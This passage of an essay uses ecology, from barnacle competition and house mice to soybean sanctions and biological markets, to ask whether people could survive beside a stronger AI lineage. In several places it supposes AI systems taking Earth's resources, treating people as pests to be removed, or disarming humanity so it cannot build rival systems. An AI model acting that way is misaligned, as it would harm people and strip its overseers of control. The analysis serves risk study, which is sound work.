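The stronger species keeps taking sites from the weaker one, which survives only by continually colonising open sites. If the stronger species fills half the sites, the weaker one has to colonise more than twice as fast as its rival. It has to be more than ten times as fast if the stronger species fills 90%, and more than a hundred times as fast if it fills 99%.

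In principle, many species can share a habitat in this way. According to *Competition and species packing in patchy environments* (2002), there is no limit on how many can do so in models that treat space as continuous, but in a version of Tilman's model with a finite number of sites, the limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of sites. Other animals can help keep sites open. On the Pacific coast of North America, Dayton (1971) found that limpets helped a weaker barnacle by reducing the survival of a stronger one.

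This route does not look promising for people beside AI agents, because the weaker side has to colonise faster, and AI systems, as Hendrycks argued, can multiply far faster than people. Making the computers that run them takes longer than copying the systems, and a large data centre may take a year or more to build, but raising a generation of people takes much longer.

### Survivors over millions of years

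Experiments last for weeks or years, so a species that seems to be coexisting may only be declining slowly. The history of life includes much longer cases of coexistence.

Mammals appeared more than 200 million years ago and lived beside dinosaurs for about 150 million years. Most were the size of a shrew or a rat, and the largest known from that time, *Repenomamus giganticus*, weighed perhaps 12 to 14 kg. Many were probably active at night, which would explain why most living mammals see colours less well than birds do. Fossils from China also include mammals that swam and others that glided between trees. After the large dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, mammals took over many of their ways of life, and within about 35 million years the largest land mammals weighed more than 10 tonnes. Mammals had survived beside the dinosaurs, but the dinosaurs had probably kept them small and limited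 their activity during the day. Some palaeontologists think that competition from other early mammals also held back the ancestors of today's species.

Bacteria lost some of their range when animals evolved. Mats of microbes covered much of the shallow sea floor until animals began to graze on them and burrow through them a little over 500 million years ago. Thick, layered mats still grow in a few places, such as part of Shark Bay in Western Australia, where the water is about twice as salty as the open sea and keeps most grazers away. Even so, bacteria still outweigh all animals combined by about 35 to 1, although plants outweigh bacteria by about 6 to 1.

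An earlier change was harder on microbes. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthesis began to build up in the air. It poisoned many microbes that had evolved without it, and they could no longer live on the planet's open surface. Their descendants live in mud, in deep water and rock without oxygen, and in the guts of animals, and include the microbes that make methane in a cow's stomach. Here too, the kinds that died out are missing from the record, because microbes leave few fossils, so nobody knows how many there were.

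These histories show that a lineage can survive a great change in who dominates the planet. But they are less encouraging for humans, because the survivors were small, and most bred quickly and could live on very little. Humans are large, breed slowly and need a lot of food. The large mammals that died out as humans spread had the same disadvantages.

### The claim that people could keep Earth

In *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, the biologist Eliot Bush (2023) applied this history to people and AI. He starts by observing that major innovations in the history of life opened new niches without closing all the old ones. When animals evolved in the oceans, they found new ways to live, such as burrowing and new kinds of hunting. Bacteria survived, some living much as before and others moving into the animals' guts.

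Advanced machines might likewise occupy a new niche without destroying the human one. Bush points out that people need oxygen and organic food, while machines do not. Machines could mine the outer planets and collect the Sun's energy in space, and perhaps people could persuade them to "leave the Earth to us". He presents this as a hope for some possible futures and does not claim it is likely.

The Scientific American essay also includes a serious argument against that hope. Bush imagines two countries run by AI systems, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's pleasures, while the other spends less on them and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology. The second becomes more powerful, may take over the first, and may eventually get rid of its own people. If this is right, people would need the AI systems that leave them alone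 to be strong enough to withstand the ones that do not.

Bush adds that early events may matter a lot. Many of the animals that appeared in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, left no descendants, and the survivors gave rise to the major groups that exist now. He concludes that people have the most influence over AI at the beginning. The argument about separate niches therefore needs a closer look at which resources people and machines would both use in the near future, when most machines will still be on Earth.

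### Energy, land, water and minerals

AI systems run on computers in data centres, which need electricity above all. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption, and expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Most of the electricity in 2024 went to ordinary computing rather than AI. The 2024 total averages 47 gigawatts over the year, while the bodies of eight billion people run on roughly 800 gigawatts of food energy. People get that energy from food rather than electricity, but they use electricity to pump water, keep food cold and run hospitals.

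Growing food and generating power can both require land. A large solar farm yields about five watts per square metre, averaged over the year. At that rate, 47 gigawatts would need about 9,500 square kilometres, or 0.06% of the world's cropland. But the agency's forecast implies that demand doubles about every five years. If that continued, data centres would need an area as large as all the world's cropland in about 55 years.

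This illustrates steady doubling, and the real figure should be much lower because growth may slow and there are other sources of power. Solar panels can also stand in deserts, and nuclear power stations take up little land. The concern is that if the best sites ran out, anyone who wanted energy and didn't need food would gain by replacing wheat with solar panels. A good field of wheat yields about 0.4 watts of food energy per square metre, and a solar farm on the same field would produce more than ten times as much energy.

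Water is less of a problem for the world as a whole. The agency estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, including water used by the power stations and chip factories that supply them. Humanity withdraws about 7,000 times as much fresh water from rivers, lakes and wells. A single large data centre can still strain the supply of a dry district. But engineers can cool computers with seawater or reuse the same water many times, whereas people and crops have no substitute for fresh water. AI agents could therefore reduce the overlap in water use at a modest cost if they had a reason to.

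The needs of people and machines overlap more for some minerals than for others. The agency expected data centres in 2030 to need about 2% as much copper as the whole world was using at the time, and about 11% as much gallium. People need copper for wiring and motors, but they could live without gallium, which goes mainly into electronics. Farming depends on phosphate and potash, which computers barely use. Bush's argument works fairly well here, since some of the minerals most important to human life are of little value to machines.

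Data centres run on electricity, which modern cities cannot function without, so their needs already overlap with people's. Data centres use only small shares of electricity, land and water, but these shares measure how much they take rather than how similar their needs are to people's. Their share of electricity is small because there are still few data centres, and growth in their number could make a harmless overlap fatal.

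Under Chesson's rule, if an AI lineage were 100 times as fit as people in the rule's sense, people could survive only if the overlap were below 0.01. Suppose there were two resources of equal value and supply, one that people mainly used and one that machines mainly used. Each side would have to use its own resource about 200 times as fast as the other side's. If each used its own only 100 times as fast, the overlap would be 0.02, and the rule predicts that people would die out. The number 100 is only an example, since nobody knows how to measure the fitness of an AI lineage relative to people. Still, the calculation shows that people could survive beside a much stronger rival only if the two sides' needs were almost entirely separate, not just mostly different.

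The rule also assumes that both sides use the resources until shortage limits them. At present, the people who own power stations, farms and data centres decide how much each side gets. The rule becomes relevant if AI systems start to acquire resources for themselves, or if the people who control them stop caring what is left for everyone else.

### Whether a clever rival could enter any niche

A stronger species often leaves a niche alone because its body is unsuited to it. An acorn barnacle cannot make itself resistant to drying out, and a lineage that evolved this resistance might grow more slowly lower on the shore. Such trade-offs leave room for *Chthamalus*. Intelligence removes many of them. People did not have to evolve thick fur to live in the Arctic, because they could make clothes from animal skins. An AI system that could design and build machines would have even more freedom,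 since it could make one kind for the desert and another for the sea floor. It could remove physical limits that protect a niche, as the opaque roof did when it let acorn barnacles take over the upper shore.

People also lack the physical tolerance that gives *Chthamalus* a refuge where its rival dies. Machines already work in a vacuum, in deep cold and at levels of radiation that would kill a person. Damp, salty air damages electronics, but a sealed case protects them. It is hard to name any place on Earth where people could live and machines could not work.

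A species that can enter a niche may gain little by doing so. Humans could, with enough effort, scrape the barnacles off every rock in Scotland and grow something else there, but they leave most of them alone because the rocks are worth very little to humans. A human refuge might similarly be a place that AI systems could enter but have no good reason to take.

Bush's suggestion about space is strongest when read this way. A solar panel in space near Earth can receive about 1,360 watts per square metre almost all the time, while the average at ground level is under 200. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI lineage that could build freely throughout the solar system would gain almost nothing by adding Earth's sunlight. Bush's objection about the two competing countries would also be much weaker, because a rival that took Earth as well would hardly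 be any stronger.

The difficulty is getting to that point. AI systems are starting on Earth and would have to use its mines, factories and power stations to build the first large industries in space. Rockets and launch sites would need metals and fuel from the same economy that feeds people. During that period, an AI lineage would get nearly all its resources from Earth, and one that held back to spare people could fall behind one that did not. The overlap between the resources used by AI systems and by people would be greatest when competition was likely to be most intense.

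People could try to create a refuge by law, for instance by reserving farmland and water for human use and requiring new data centres to supply their own power. These laws would work only as long as someone could enforce them. Wildlife reserves have the same weakness, because the animals depend on rangers they cannot replace. People could avoid such dependence by keeping control of land and power supplies while AI systems still need human permission to use them.

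## Survival by living on what the stronger species leaves

Green anoles and *Chthamalus* barnacles survived in places their rivals did not fill. House mice, house sparrows and black rats moved into the settlements of humans, a far stronger species, where they eat what people drop, store or throw away. This is called commensalism as long as the animals benefit and people are hardly affected.

### Mice in the first villages

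About 15,000 years ago, some 3,000 years before farming, hunter-gatherers called Natufians began to stay in one place for long periods at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. Their small stores of wild grain probably attracted mice. Weissbrod, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *Origins of house mice in ecological niches created by settled hunter-gatherers*, traced how this affected the house mouse and the short-tailed *Mus macedonicus*, which tolerates people less well. The two species have slightly different molar outlines, so the team could tell them apart by their fossil teeth in deposits spanning 200,000 years.

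The short-tailed mouse was the usual species before people settled. House mice displaced it during long periods of settlement, but their share fell when the Natufians moved around more. Bittel's *Humans 'Domesticated' Mice 15,000 Years Ago* (2017) reports that house mice made up 80% of the mice in a layer 12,000 to 13,000 years old at Ain Mallaha in the Jordan Valley. *How the house mouse found its home* (Science News Explores) reports that the short-tailed mouse returned when people later left such settlements for about 1,000 years.

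Teeth alone cannot show that settlement caused these swings, because people tended to move more when the climate turned dry, and the dry weather could have affected the mice directly. To separate the two effects, Weissbrod trapped two species of spiny mice in and around the settlements of Maasai herders in southern Kenya. The two were about equally common in the area, but one made up 87% of the catch inside the houses. Both lived in the same climate, so something about the houses must have favoured that species.

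Cucchi, Papayianni and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Near Eastern origins and European dispersal*, traced the spread of the house mouse using 829 specimens from 43 archaeological contexts. It reached Cyprus by about 10,800 years ago, evidently as a stowaway. But all ten specimens from early farming sites in mainland Greece belonged to a wild species. House mice reached southern Europe only about 4,000 years ago, when Bronze Age people were building larger settlements and shipping more goods between them. Farming villages alone were apparently not enough to spread the mice everywhere.

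The house mouse competed with another mouse species, and people unintentionally decided the outcome because their houses changed which species was stronger. If humans lived on what AI systems left over, they too might have to compete for it, perhaps with simpler machines that could use the same energy and material.

### Sparrows and starch

Living on leftovers can change a species' body. Mark Ravinet and colleagues (2018) compared the genomes of house sparrows that live beside people with those of the Bactrianus sparrow, a Central Asian form of the same species that does not. Bactrianus sparrows migrate, eat wild grass seed and are wary of people, according to Audubon's *How the House Sparrow Conquered the World Is Encoded in Its Genes*. The team looked for stretches of DNA that natural selection had recently changed only in the sparrows that live beside people. The strongest signal came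 from a stretch containing *COL11A*, which affects skull growth, and *AMY2A*, from a family of genes for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch.

The result fits a bird that switched from wild seeds to farmers' grain, but it does not show which gene mattered, because neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together. Selection for a stronger beak could also have spread the new form of the starch gene, or selection for the starch gene could have spread the stronger beak. In *How the house sparrows came to be* (2018), Ravinet links the changes to the rise of farming but says the team has more work to do. Science Norway's *House sparrows and humans are old buddies* likewise reports that the researchers need to do more work before they can say whether starchy human food caused the change.

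Other evidence supports both possibilities. *Beak and skull shapes of human commensal and non-commensal house sparrows* reports that house sparrows living alongside humans have more robust skulls and longer, more pointed beaks than those that don't, as expected if they had adapted to eating cultivated cereals. *Of starch and spit* (Janiak 2019) describes research showing that animals living alongside humans have several copies of the amylase gene and high levels of the enzyme in their saliva.

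Such adaptation can leave a species dependent on its host. *The house sparrow in the service of basic and applied biology* notes that some sparrow populations have died out in places without people. When the last 36 residents left the Scottish islands of St Kilda in 1930, the house mice there also died out within a few years, while the field mice survived.

### When the host changes its habits

A commensal species can also decline if its host survives but changes how it lives. Black rats spread through the Roman Empire in its first centuries but seldom lived beyond its northern border. Their bones become scarce from the fifth century, as the western empire broke up, and the rats may have disappeared from Britain. They reappear in northern European trading towns in the ninth and tenth centuries.

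Archaeologists have few animal bones from the centuries in between, so the gap might only have been due to a lack of finds. Yu, Jamieson and colleagues tested this in *Palaeogenomic analysis of black rat (Rattus rattus) reveals multiple European introductions* (2022) by sequencing the genomes of 36 ancient and three modern rats. The Roman and medieval rats of temperate Europe formed two genetic groups, which means the medieval population largely replaced the Roman one between the sixth and tenth centuries. About 8% of the medieval rats' ancestry came from Roman rats in western Europe, so a remnant of the Roman population had probably survived, perhaps in France or the Iberian Peninsula.

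The Roman economy had moved grain in bulk between dense settlements, and the end of those shipments could explain why black rats declined. Grain weevils also seem to have vanished from the northern provinces and returned in the Middle Ages. But plague reached the Mediterranean in 541 and the climate cooled at about the same time, and Yu and colleagues cannot separate the three possible causes. Black rats declined again after the eighteenth century, although European towns still had plenty of food, most likely because brown rats had arrived and were better at getting it.

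House sparrows have declined in modern cities even though the cities have grown. Observers counted 2,603 sparrows in London's Kensington Gardens in 1925 and eight in 2000. The early decline followed the switch from horses to motor vehicles, which removed the oats that horses spilled and the undigested grain in their dung. The later decline is harder to explain. Researchers have suggested a shortage of insects for the chicks, fewer nesting holes in buildings, air pollution, cats and disease. When one team put out mealworms for sparrows in London's suburbs, the birds raised more young but the number of breeding adults did not rise, so a lack of insects cannot be the whole explanation.

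Londoners replaced horses to get faster transport, not to harm sparrows. But the sparrows' food supply depended on the horses, which Londoners had no reason to keep.

### Tolerated animals and pests

Hosts do not always stay indifferent to the species that live on their leftovers. Weissbrod told Gizmodo that the mice did the Natufians neither good nor harm. Scientific American's *Of Mice and Men* reports that the Maasai he visited, who store little grain, had no strong feelings about the mice in their homes, while neighbouring farmers, who do store grain, talked mostly about how to get rid of the mice.

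Whether the host tolerates the animals depends on how much harm they do. Rats and mice now do billions of euros' worth of damage to food stores each year and spread disease, and people respond with traps, poison and cats. The animals have survived mainly because they breed quickly and hide well, so killing the last ones takes more effort than it is worth. People breed slowly and live in large, conspicuous settlements, so they would be much easier to remove than mice if an AI lineage came to see them as pests.

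Humans could also be more trouble than mice, because they could cut off an AI lineage's electricity, attack its data centres or develop a rival AI system with different goals. A lineage that left them alone would have to accept this danger as well as the loss of the resources they used. It could reduce the danger without killing anyone, by taking away people's ability to build rival systems. Humanity would then keep its numbers but lose control over much of its future.

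### A small share of a large supply

One hopeful argument is that an advanced AI lineage would have so many resources that it could support humans with a tiny share of them, perhaps no more than the two-billionth of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. The lineage would not need to be fond of humans, just as people are not fond of plankton and mostly ignore them.

The best defence of this claim adds two points. First, removing people would also take resources. They would resist, and the last few would be hard to find, so leaving them alone might take less effort than fighting them. Second, AI systems might care about people a little, because developers train them on human writing and reward them for helping. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar argument that even very slight concern could be enough. If an AI lineage spent a millionth of its resources on helping people, that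 could cover Earth's sunlight 2,000 times over.

In 2024 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that even a small gift needs a giver who wants to make it. His example was Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury goods group LVMH, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault would not miss $77, but that is no reason to expect him to give it to any particular stranger. Many other people would like the money, and an AI lineage would likewise have many other uses for a small share of its energy.

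Indifference protects a weaker species when collecting a resource would take the stronger one more effort than the resource is worth. Mice do not depend on anyone's generosity, because people gain too little from crumbs to sweep up every one. Earth's sunlight might be different. A lineage that had already built collectors around most of the Sun might need no more effort per square kilometre to catch the light that falls on Earth than to catch the rest. This is a strong objection to the claim that indifference is enough.

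Yudkowsky's example does not refute Christiano's version, in which the AI lineage cares a little about people. Rich people do give money to strangers, though they choose which ones. The dispute then depends on whether training would produce even a slight concern for people, and whether that concern would be for people as they are. A lineage with a faint interest in humans might satisfy it by keeping a few thousand as pets or by storing human DNA.

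### Two states and a growing gap

Even an AI system that wanted to support people might be unable to do so if it had to compete with systems that did not. Eliot Bush's Scientific American essay argues this through its example of two AI-run states, in which the state that spends less on its people overtakes the other. He concludes that most organisms live close to the edge of survival, and that people should not expect competition to let them live in comfort permanently.

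Bush gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows that his argument depends on a small difference in growth compounding over time. Suppose two states start with equal output, and each would grow by 20% a year if it reinvested everything. The first spends a share *s* of its output on its people and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 20% × (1 − *s*). Its rival spends nothing on people and grows by the full 20%. If *s* is 10%, the first state grows by 18% a year. The rival is only 1.7% larger after one year, but about twice as large after 41 years.

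Growth like this could not continue forever. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, and an economy whose power use started at that level and grew by 20% a year would need the Sun's whole output after about 170 years. The table shows how far ahead the rival would be by then.

| Share of output spent on people | Years until the rival is twice as large | Rival's size after 170 years, as a multiple of the generous state's |
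|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 17 |
| 1% | 416 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | about 4,200 | 1.03 |
| One part in two billion | about 8 billion | practically 1 |

If the generous state spent 10%, it would probably lose to a hostile rival. At 0.1%, it would hardly fall behind before growth had to slow. Faster growth would shorten the times in the middle column, but it would use up the Sun's output sooner.

In the table, spending on people rises in step with the economy. If the state instead keeps the same number of people at the same standard of living, the cost stays at 10% of its first year's output. After ten years the generous state has grown to 5.7 times its original size and the rival to 6.2 times. The rival's percentage lead then barely grows, and it never exceeds about 11%, or seven months of growth. If the fixed cost were half of the first year's output, the rival would end up twice as large as the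 generous state.

Bush's conclusion therefore follows if people demand a constant share of a growing economy, but it is much weaker if they accept a fixed amount. It also depends on how much a lead matters. An 11% advantage might be too small to risk a war over, or decisive if the first state to develop some weapon could disarm its rival. The early years would be the most dangerous in either case. Household consumption now accounts for more than half of world output, so a state that no longer needed its people's work could gain a great deal at first by cutting what they received.

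### When the cost is too small for selection

When many AI lineages compete, selection favours those that avoid a fitness cost, but random change, which biologists call genetic drift, also affects which lineages spread. In a population of N individuals, drift usually outweighs a cost *s* when *s* is well below 1/N.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula that shows where the change happens. If one individual has an advantage *s* over the others, the chance that its descendants eventually replace everyone else's is approximately

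(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Suppose 100 lineages all spend some resources on people, and one stops. If stopping had no effect on copying, that lineage would have a 1% chance of taking over, the same as any other. A copying advantage of 0.1% would raise its chance only to 1.1%, so selection would hardly matter. An advantage of 1% would raise it to 2.3%, and an advantage of 10% would raise it to 18%. Other lineages could also stop, so even the smaller chances would add up over time.

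In a population of a million, by contrast, an advantage of 0.1% is 1,000 times the threshold. Software is easy to copy, so the population could be very large, but the threshold depends on how many lineages separately give up resources to support people. A million copies that share one budget for supporting people would count as one competitor. Leaving Earth its sunlight would be a sacrifice of one part in two billion, too small for selection to act on unless about two billion or more lineages competed and each gave up a share in proportion to its resources.

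Even if sparing people used so few resources that selection did not remove the habit, people would not be safe, because selection would not preserve it either. Suppose one copy in 1,000 loses the habit at each round of copying and nothing restores it. After about 700 rounds, half of the lineages would have lost it, even though losing it gave them no advantage. Exact copying would slow this loss, but developers deliberately change AI systems between versions, so they would need to check that each new version still spared people and correct it if it did not.

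## Survival by exchanging services

A weaker species is safer if the stronger one would suffer from its loss, as in a mutualism, where both species gain. Bacteria in the roots of beans supply the plants with nitrogen, ants guard aphids in return for sugar, and small fish eat the parasites on larger fish. By contrast, nobody was worse off when the house mice of St Kilda died out after the last people left the island.

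Some mutualisms have lasted for tens of millions of years, though such exchanges look easy to spoil. Providing a service usually takes energy that the provider could have put into its own young, so one that gave less and still collected its reward would leave more descendants. Biologists call such an individual a cheat, even if it is a bacterium with no intentions. After enough generations, the whole species would consist of cheats unless something made providing the service worthwhile.

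### What keeps an exchange honest

A species can sometimes provide a service without giving up anything it needs. Aphids drink plant sap, which contains more sugar than they can use, and excrete the surplus as a sweet liquid called honeydew. Ants eat it and drive off the aphids' enemies. An aphid would gain nothing by holding honeydew back, because it has to get rid of the liquid anyway.

The caterpillars of many blue butterflies also feed ants, but with a nectar that takes effort to make. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological markets*, report an experiment in which single caterpillars made more nectar when two ants attended them instead of one, and less again when there were many ants. A caterpillar with plenty of guards can apparently give each of them less.

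When providing a service means giving something up, the receiver can keep the provider honest by going elsewhere. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus*, a finger-length wrasse of Indo-Pacific reefs, eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. But it prefers to eat their protective mucus, which harms them. *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force* distinguishes two kinds of client. Resident fish can reach only one cleaner, so they queue for service or come back later. Choosy fish range over several cleaners' territories and usually leave a cleaner for good if it ignores them.

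The experimenters imitated the two kinds of client with plastic plates that carried equal amounts of food. They removed the "choosy" plate if the cleaner did not visit it first, and left the "resident" plate in place. The cleaners soon learned to start with the choosy plate. Since the food was the same on both, their only reason to do so was that the choosy plate would otherwise be removed. Resident clients cannot threaten to leave, and on the reef they often chase a cleaner that has bitten them.

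A species that cannot leave its partner can also stop supplying it. Yucca moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay their eggs in them, and the caterpillars eat some of the seeds. A moth that lays more eggs in a flower gets more young from it but leaves the plant fewer seeds. Some yuccas drop flowers that hold too many eggs, and the young moths in them die.

### The soybean experiment

Soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, which are small swellings on their roots. The plant feeds the bacteria, and they fix nitrogen, meaning they convert nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use. This takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to multiply. Several bacterial lineages usually share one plant, so a lineage that fixed no nitrogen could live off the work of the others. Such strains are common in some soils, and legumes cannot reliably keep them out. In 2003, Toby Kiers and three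 colleagues investigated why these strains had not taken over.

The researchers used a single strain of bacteria and changed the gas around the roots, so that the bacteria they compared differed only in whether they fixed nitrogen. Some nodules received air, which is about 80% nitrogen. Others received a mixture in which argon replaced nearly all the nitrogen, which the team estimated cut fixation to about 1% of normal. They treated whole plants for up to three months, half of the root system in 12 other plants for five weeks, and single nodules for ten days, each time with a matching control in air.

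The reproductive success of the bacteria that stopped fixing nitrogen fell by about 50%. If the plants had treated all nodules alike, these bacteria should have multiplied faster, because they were saving energy. The nitrogen-starved nodules were also smaller in the half-root and single-nodule tests, and bacteria from these nodules survived less well during five months in sand.

Within two days, those nodules had less oxygen inside and let less in, so the plants had probably restricted the oxygen that the bacteria need to grow. A lack of nitrogen is an unlikely explanation, because the team calculated that even 1% of normal fixation would have supplied enough nitrogen for the bacteria to quadruple during the ten-day test.

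Biologists call such a response a sanction. *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (West, Kiers and colleagues) showed with a model that individuals benefit from imposing sanctions, so the plant need not act for the good of the partnership. A plant that stops supplying a useless nodule has more left for the productive ones. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (Chen, Raisin and colleagues, 2025) found that a small relative of alfalfa responds to unproductive bacteria by shutting down the functions that support them and switching on its defences.

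Sanctions don't always work, however. Each of Kiers's nodules contained one strain, but two strains can share a nodule, and a plant that cuts off the whole nodule harms both. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* describes bean plants given both normal bacteria and mutants unable to fix nitrogen. About 40% of the nodules contained both, and in those the mutants outcompeted the normal bacteria. Plants may also overlook small differences. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* notes that earlier experiments compared strains that differed by about 50% in how well they fixed nitrogen, so a strain that was only slightly worse might escape sanctions.

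When individuals choose good partners, bad ones can become so rare that choosing no longer helps. Because choosing takes effort, selection can then eliminate the habit, and cheats can return. Theorists have found that the habit lasts if new bad partners keep appearing. People could make a similar mistake with AI systems. If the systems behaved well for years, inspecting them would look like a waste of money, and a government or company that stopped inspecting would save money until the first serious failure.

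### What a partner is worth

Sanctions and choice explain why a partner provides a service at all, but not how the two sides divide the gains. Noë and Hammerstein compare the division to prices in a market, where a trader does badly if many others offer the same thing. They illustrate this with two imaginary desert animals. A snake called the boa constructor builds a nest mound and guards it against egg thieves. A shadowbird lays its eggs in the same nest, and the shade of its tail keeps the eggs of both from overheating.

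Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird, and six with a long-tailed bird. The bird can raise six young in a guarded nest and none without one, but growing a short tail reduces this benefit by the equivalent of one egg, and growing a long tail reduces it by the equivalent of three.

Suppose that only one bird seeks the nest. The snake would prefer a bird with a long tail, but she accepts a short-tailed one because she would have four eggs with it and only two without a bird. The bird therefore grows a short tail and has five offspring, while the snake has four.

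Now suppose two birds apply, and each has to grow its tail before the snake chooses. She takes the bird with the longer tail, or picks one at random if the tails match. The table gives the first bird's expected number of offspring, after subtracting those it loses by growing its tail.

| First bird's tail | If the second bird's tail is short | If the second bird's tail is long |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −1 |
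| Long | 3 | 0 |

A long tail is better whatever the other bird does, so both birds grow one. The snake now gets six eggs, and each bird's expected gain falls from five to zero, since one raises the equivalent of three young while the other has spent resources on a tail and has no nest. The snake is no stronger than before, and the birds' service is just as valuable. The outcome changed only because she can replace either bird with the other.

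A small surplus of birds would not have this effect in a large population. With R short-tailed birds for every snake, each finds a nest with probability 1/R and has 6/R − 1 offspring on average. A bird that grew a long tail would nearly always find a nest and would have 3 offspring on average. Long-tailed birds therefore have more offspring once there are more than 1.5 birds for each snake. This assumes that snakes can compare birds easily. When comparing partners is difficult, poor service can persist in the model even if there are far more birds than nests.

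Noë and Hammerstein mention that even non-living sources can compete in a biological market. Suppose only one bird applies, but the snake can shade her nest with branches instead. The branches work as well as a long tail, but they leave no room for a bird, and she has one egg fewer if she uses them. She can have five eggs without any partner, so she turns away a short-tailed bird. The bird has to grow a long tail to be accepted, which reduces its gain from five to three. If the branches didn't reduce the number of eggs, she would have six with them, and no bird could offer her more.

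Noë and Hammerstein limit their theory to cases in which neither side can take what it wants by force. Ants and aphids are a borderline case. Ants can eat the aphids they guard, but a live aphid is usually worth more to them because it keeps producing honeydew. In 1954 the entomologist M. J. Way switched ants from guarding aphids to eating them by offering the ants a better source of sugar. Some ants also seem to suppress wing growth in their aphids, which stops the aphids from leaving. The aphids gain protection from other predators, but they lose much of their freedom to move, and their safety depends on what other food the ants can find.

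### How mutualisms end

In a 2006 review, Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms distinguished three ways mutualisms break down: a partner dies out, one side becomes a parasite of the other, or one side abandons the exchange. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) also considers species switching to new partners.

When one species goes extinct, its partner can die out too if it has no alternative. A Hawaiian cliff plant called ʻōlulu stopped setting seed in the wild, probably because the moth that pollinated it had disappeared or become too rare, and botanists had to climb down the cliffs to pollinate it by hand. A partner can also become a parasite. Some yucca moths descend from pollinators but no longer carry pollen, and they lay their eggs in fruit that grew from flowers other moths pollinated.

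Abandonment is the risk most relevant to a weaker partner, because the stronger side can leave without hostility. Most land plants trade sugars for phosphorus with fungi that live in their roots. Biologists who compared species across the plant family tree found about 25 separate lineages that had given up these fungi completely. The loss lasted only where plants found other microbial partners or another way to get nutrients. Pines switched to different fungi, sundews trap insects, and many proteas grow dense mats of fine roots that release phosphorus from the soil. Plants that gave up the fungi without a substitute probably died out.

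Legumes treat their bacteria similarly, forming fewer nodules in fertilised soil because absorbing nitrogen takes less energy than feeding bacteria that fix it. The bacteria can also become less beneficial. Researchers grew clover in a greenhouse with rhizobia from experimental plots in Michigan that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years. It grew 17% to 30% less than clover with rhizobia from unfertilised plots. Both changes weakened the exchange without either partner becoming hostile.

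An exchange can also break down while both sides still need it. Whistling-thorn acacias in East Africa house ants in swollen thorns and feed them nectar, and the ants attack animals that browse on the leaves. Ecologists in Kenya fenced elephants, giraffes and other large browsers out of some plots. Ten years later, the trees inside the fences were producing fewer swollen thorns and less nectar. The ant species that protects the trees best occupied fewer of them, and a species that protects them poorly occupied more. Trees occupied by the second species grew more slowly and died more often. Even without large browsers, the trees still needed ants to protect them from insects such as wood-boring beetles.

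### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Some writers expect humans and advanced AI to reach a similar accommodation. In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals differ from those of its makers. Brennan-Marquez thinks such a system would more likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because most relations between powerful agents with different goals turn out that way. Many people instead assume that it would subjugate or exterminate humanity.

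Brennan-Marquez illustrates each outcome with a species that might have worried about the rise of humans around 10,000 BC. Bees had little to fear, because people came to value pollination and now protect them. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but swimming away is easier than trying to exterminate the other species. People rarely think about plankton. He acknowledges that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for much rainforest life, but he considers extermination a rare outcome.

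He anticipates the objection that AGI would be far more capable than any species in these examples. He replies that greater capability would make it easier to exterminate people, but also easier to avoid or work with them, so it gives no reason to expect a worse mix of outcomes. An AGI could employ people for their senses and hands, or preserve them in case they became useful later. Attacking them would bring losses because weak groups fight back, often with great ingenuity.

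The biology supports part of this. Mutualism between very unequal species is common, and the weaker side's ability to strike back matters. Ethiopian wolves, one of Brennan-Marquez's examples, walk among gelada monkeys without eating the infants, and catch rodents more easily there. In one observed case, a wolf seized a young gelada, and the other monkeys forced it to drop the infant, drove it away and kept it from returning. The wolf lost a good hunting ground, a sanction much like the soybean's.

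His count of peaceful relations is weaker evidence. It has the survivorship bias described earlier, since it leaves out the species that people exterminated. It also includes the many sea creatures that people seldom meet. An AI lineage would start within human society and use the same power stations, so the fate of animals in the path of human settlement is a better guide than the fate of those sea creatures.

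The argument that capability makes no difference also fails when one side can be replaced. Suppose that an AI lineage would gain 10 units by taking people's resources but lose 15 in removing the people, while trading with them would gain it 5. It would do better to trade. If greater capability cuts the loss from removal to 1 and raises the gain from trade to 8, both options improve, as Brennan-Marquez says they would, but removal now yields 9 and is the better choice. With other numbers, trade would still be better. But capability also tends to lower the value of trade, because a system that can build its own orchid-hunting robots, to take his example, has less use for human orchid hunters.

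Bees show the same weakness, because people need pollination rather than any particular bee, and farmers can rent honeybee hives or buy reared bumblebees. Franklin's bumblebee, which lived in a small part of Oregon and California, has not been seen since 2006. Some entomologists suspect that a disease from commercially reared bumblebees killed it. If they are right, its replacement helped to destroy it without anyone intending harm.

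### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans often point out that humans do not trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this mistakes the reason humans don't, since ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects off crops, or finding leaks inside walls. People cannot take this work by force, because killing the ants would yield only dirt and crumbs.

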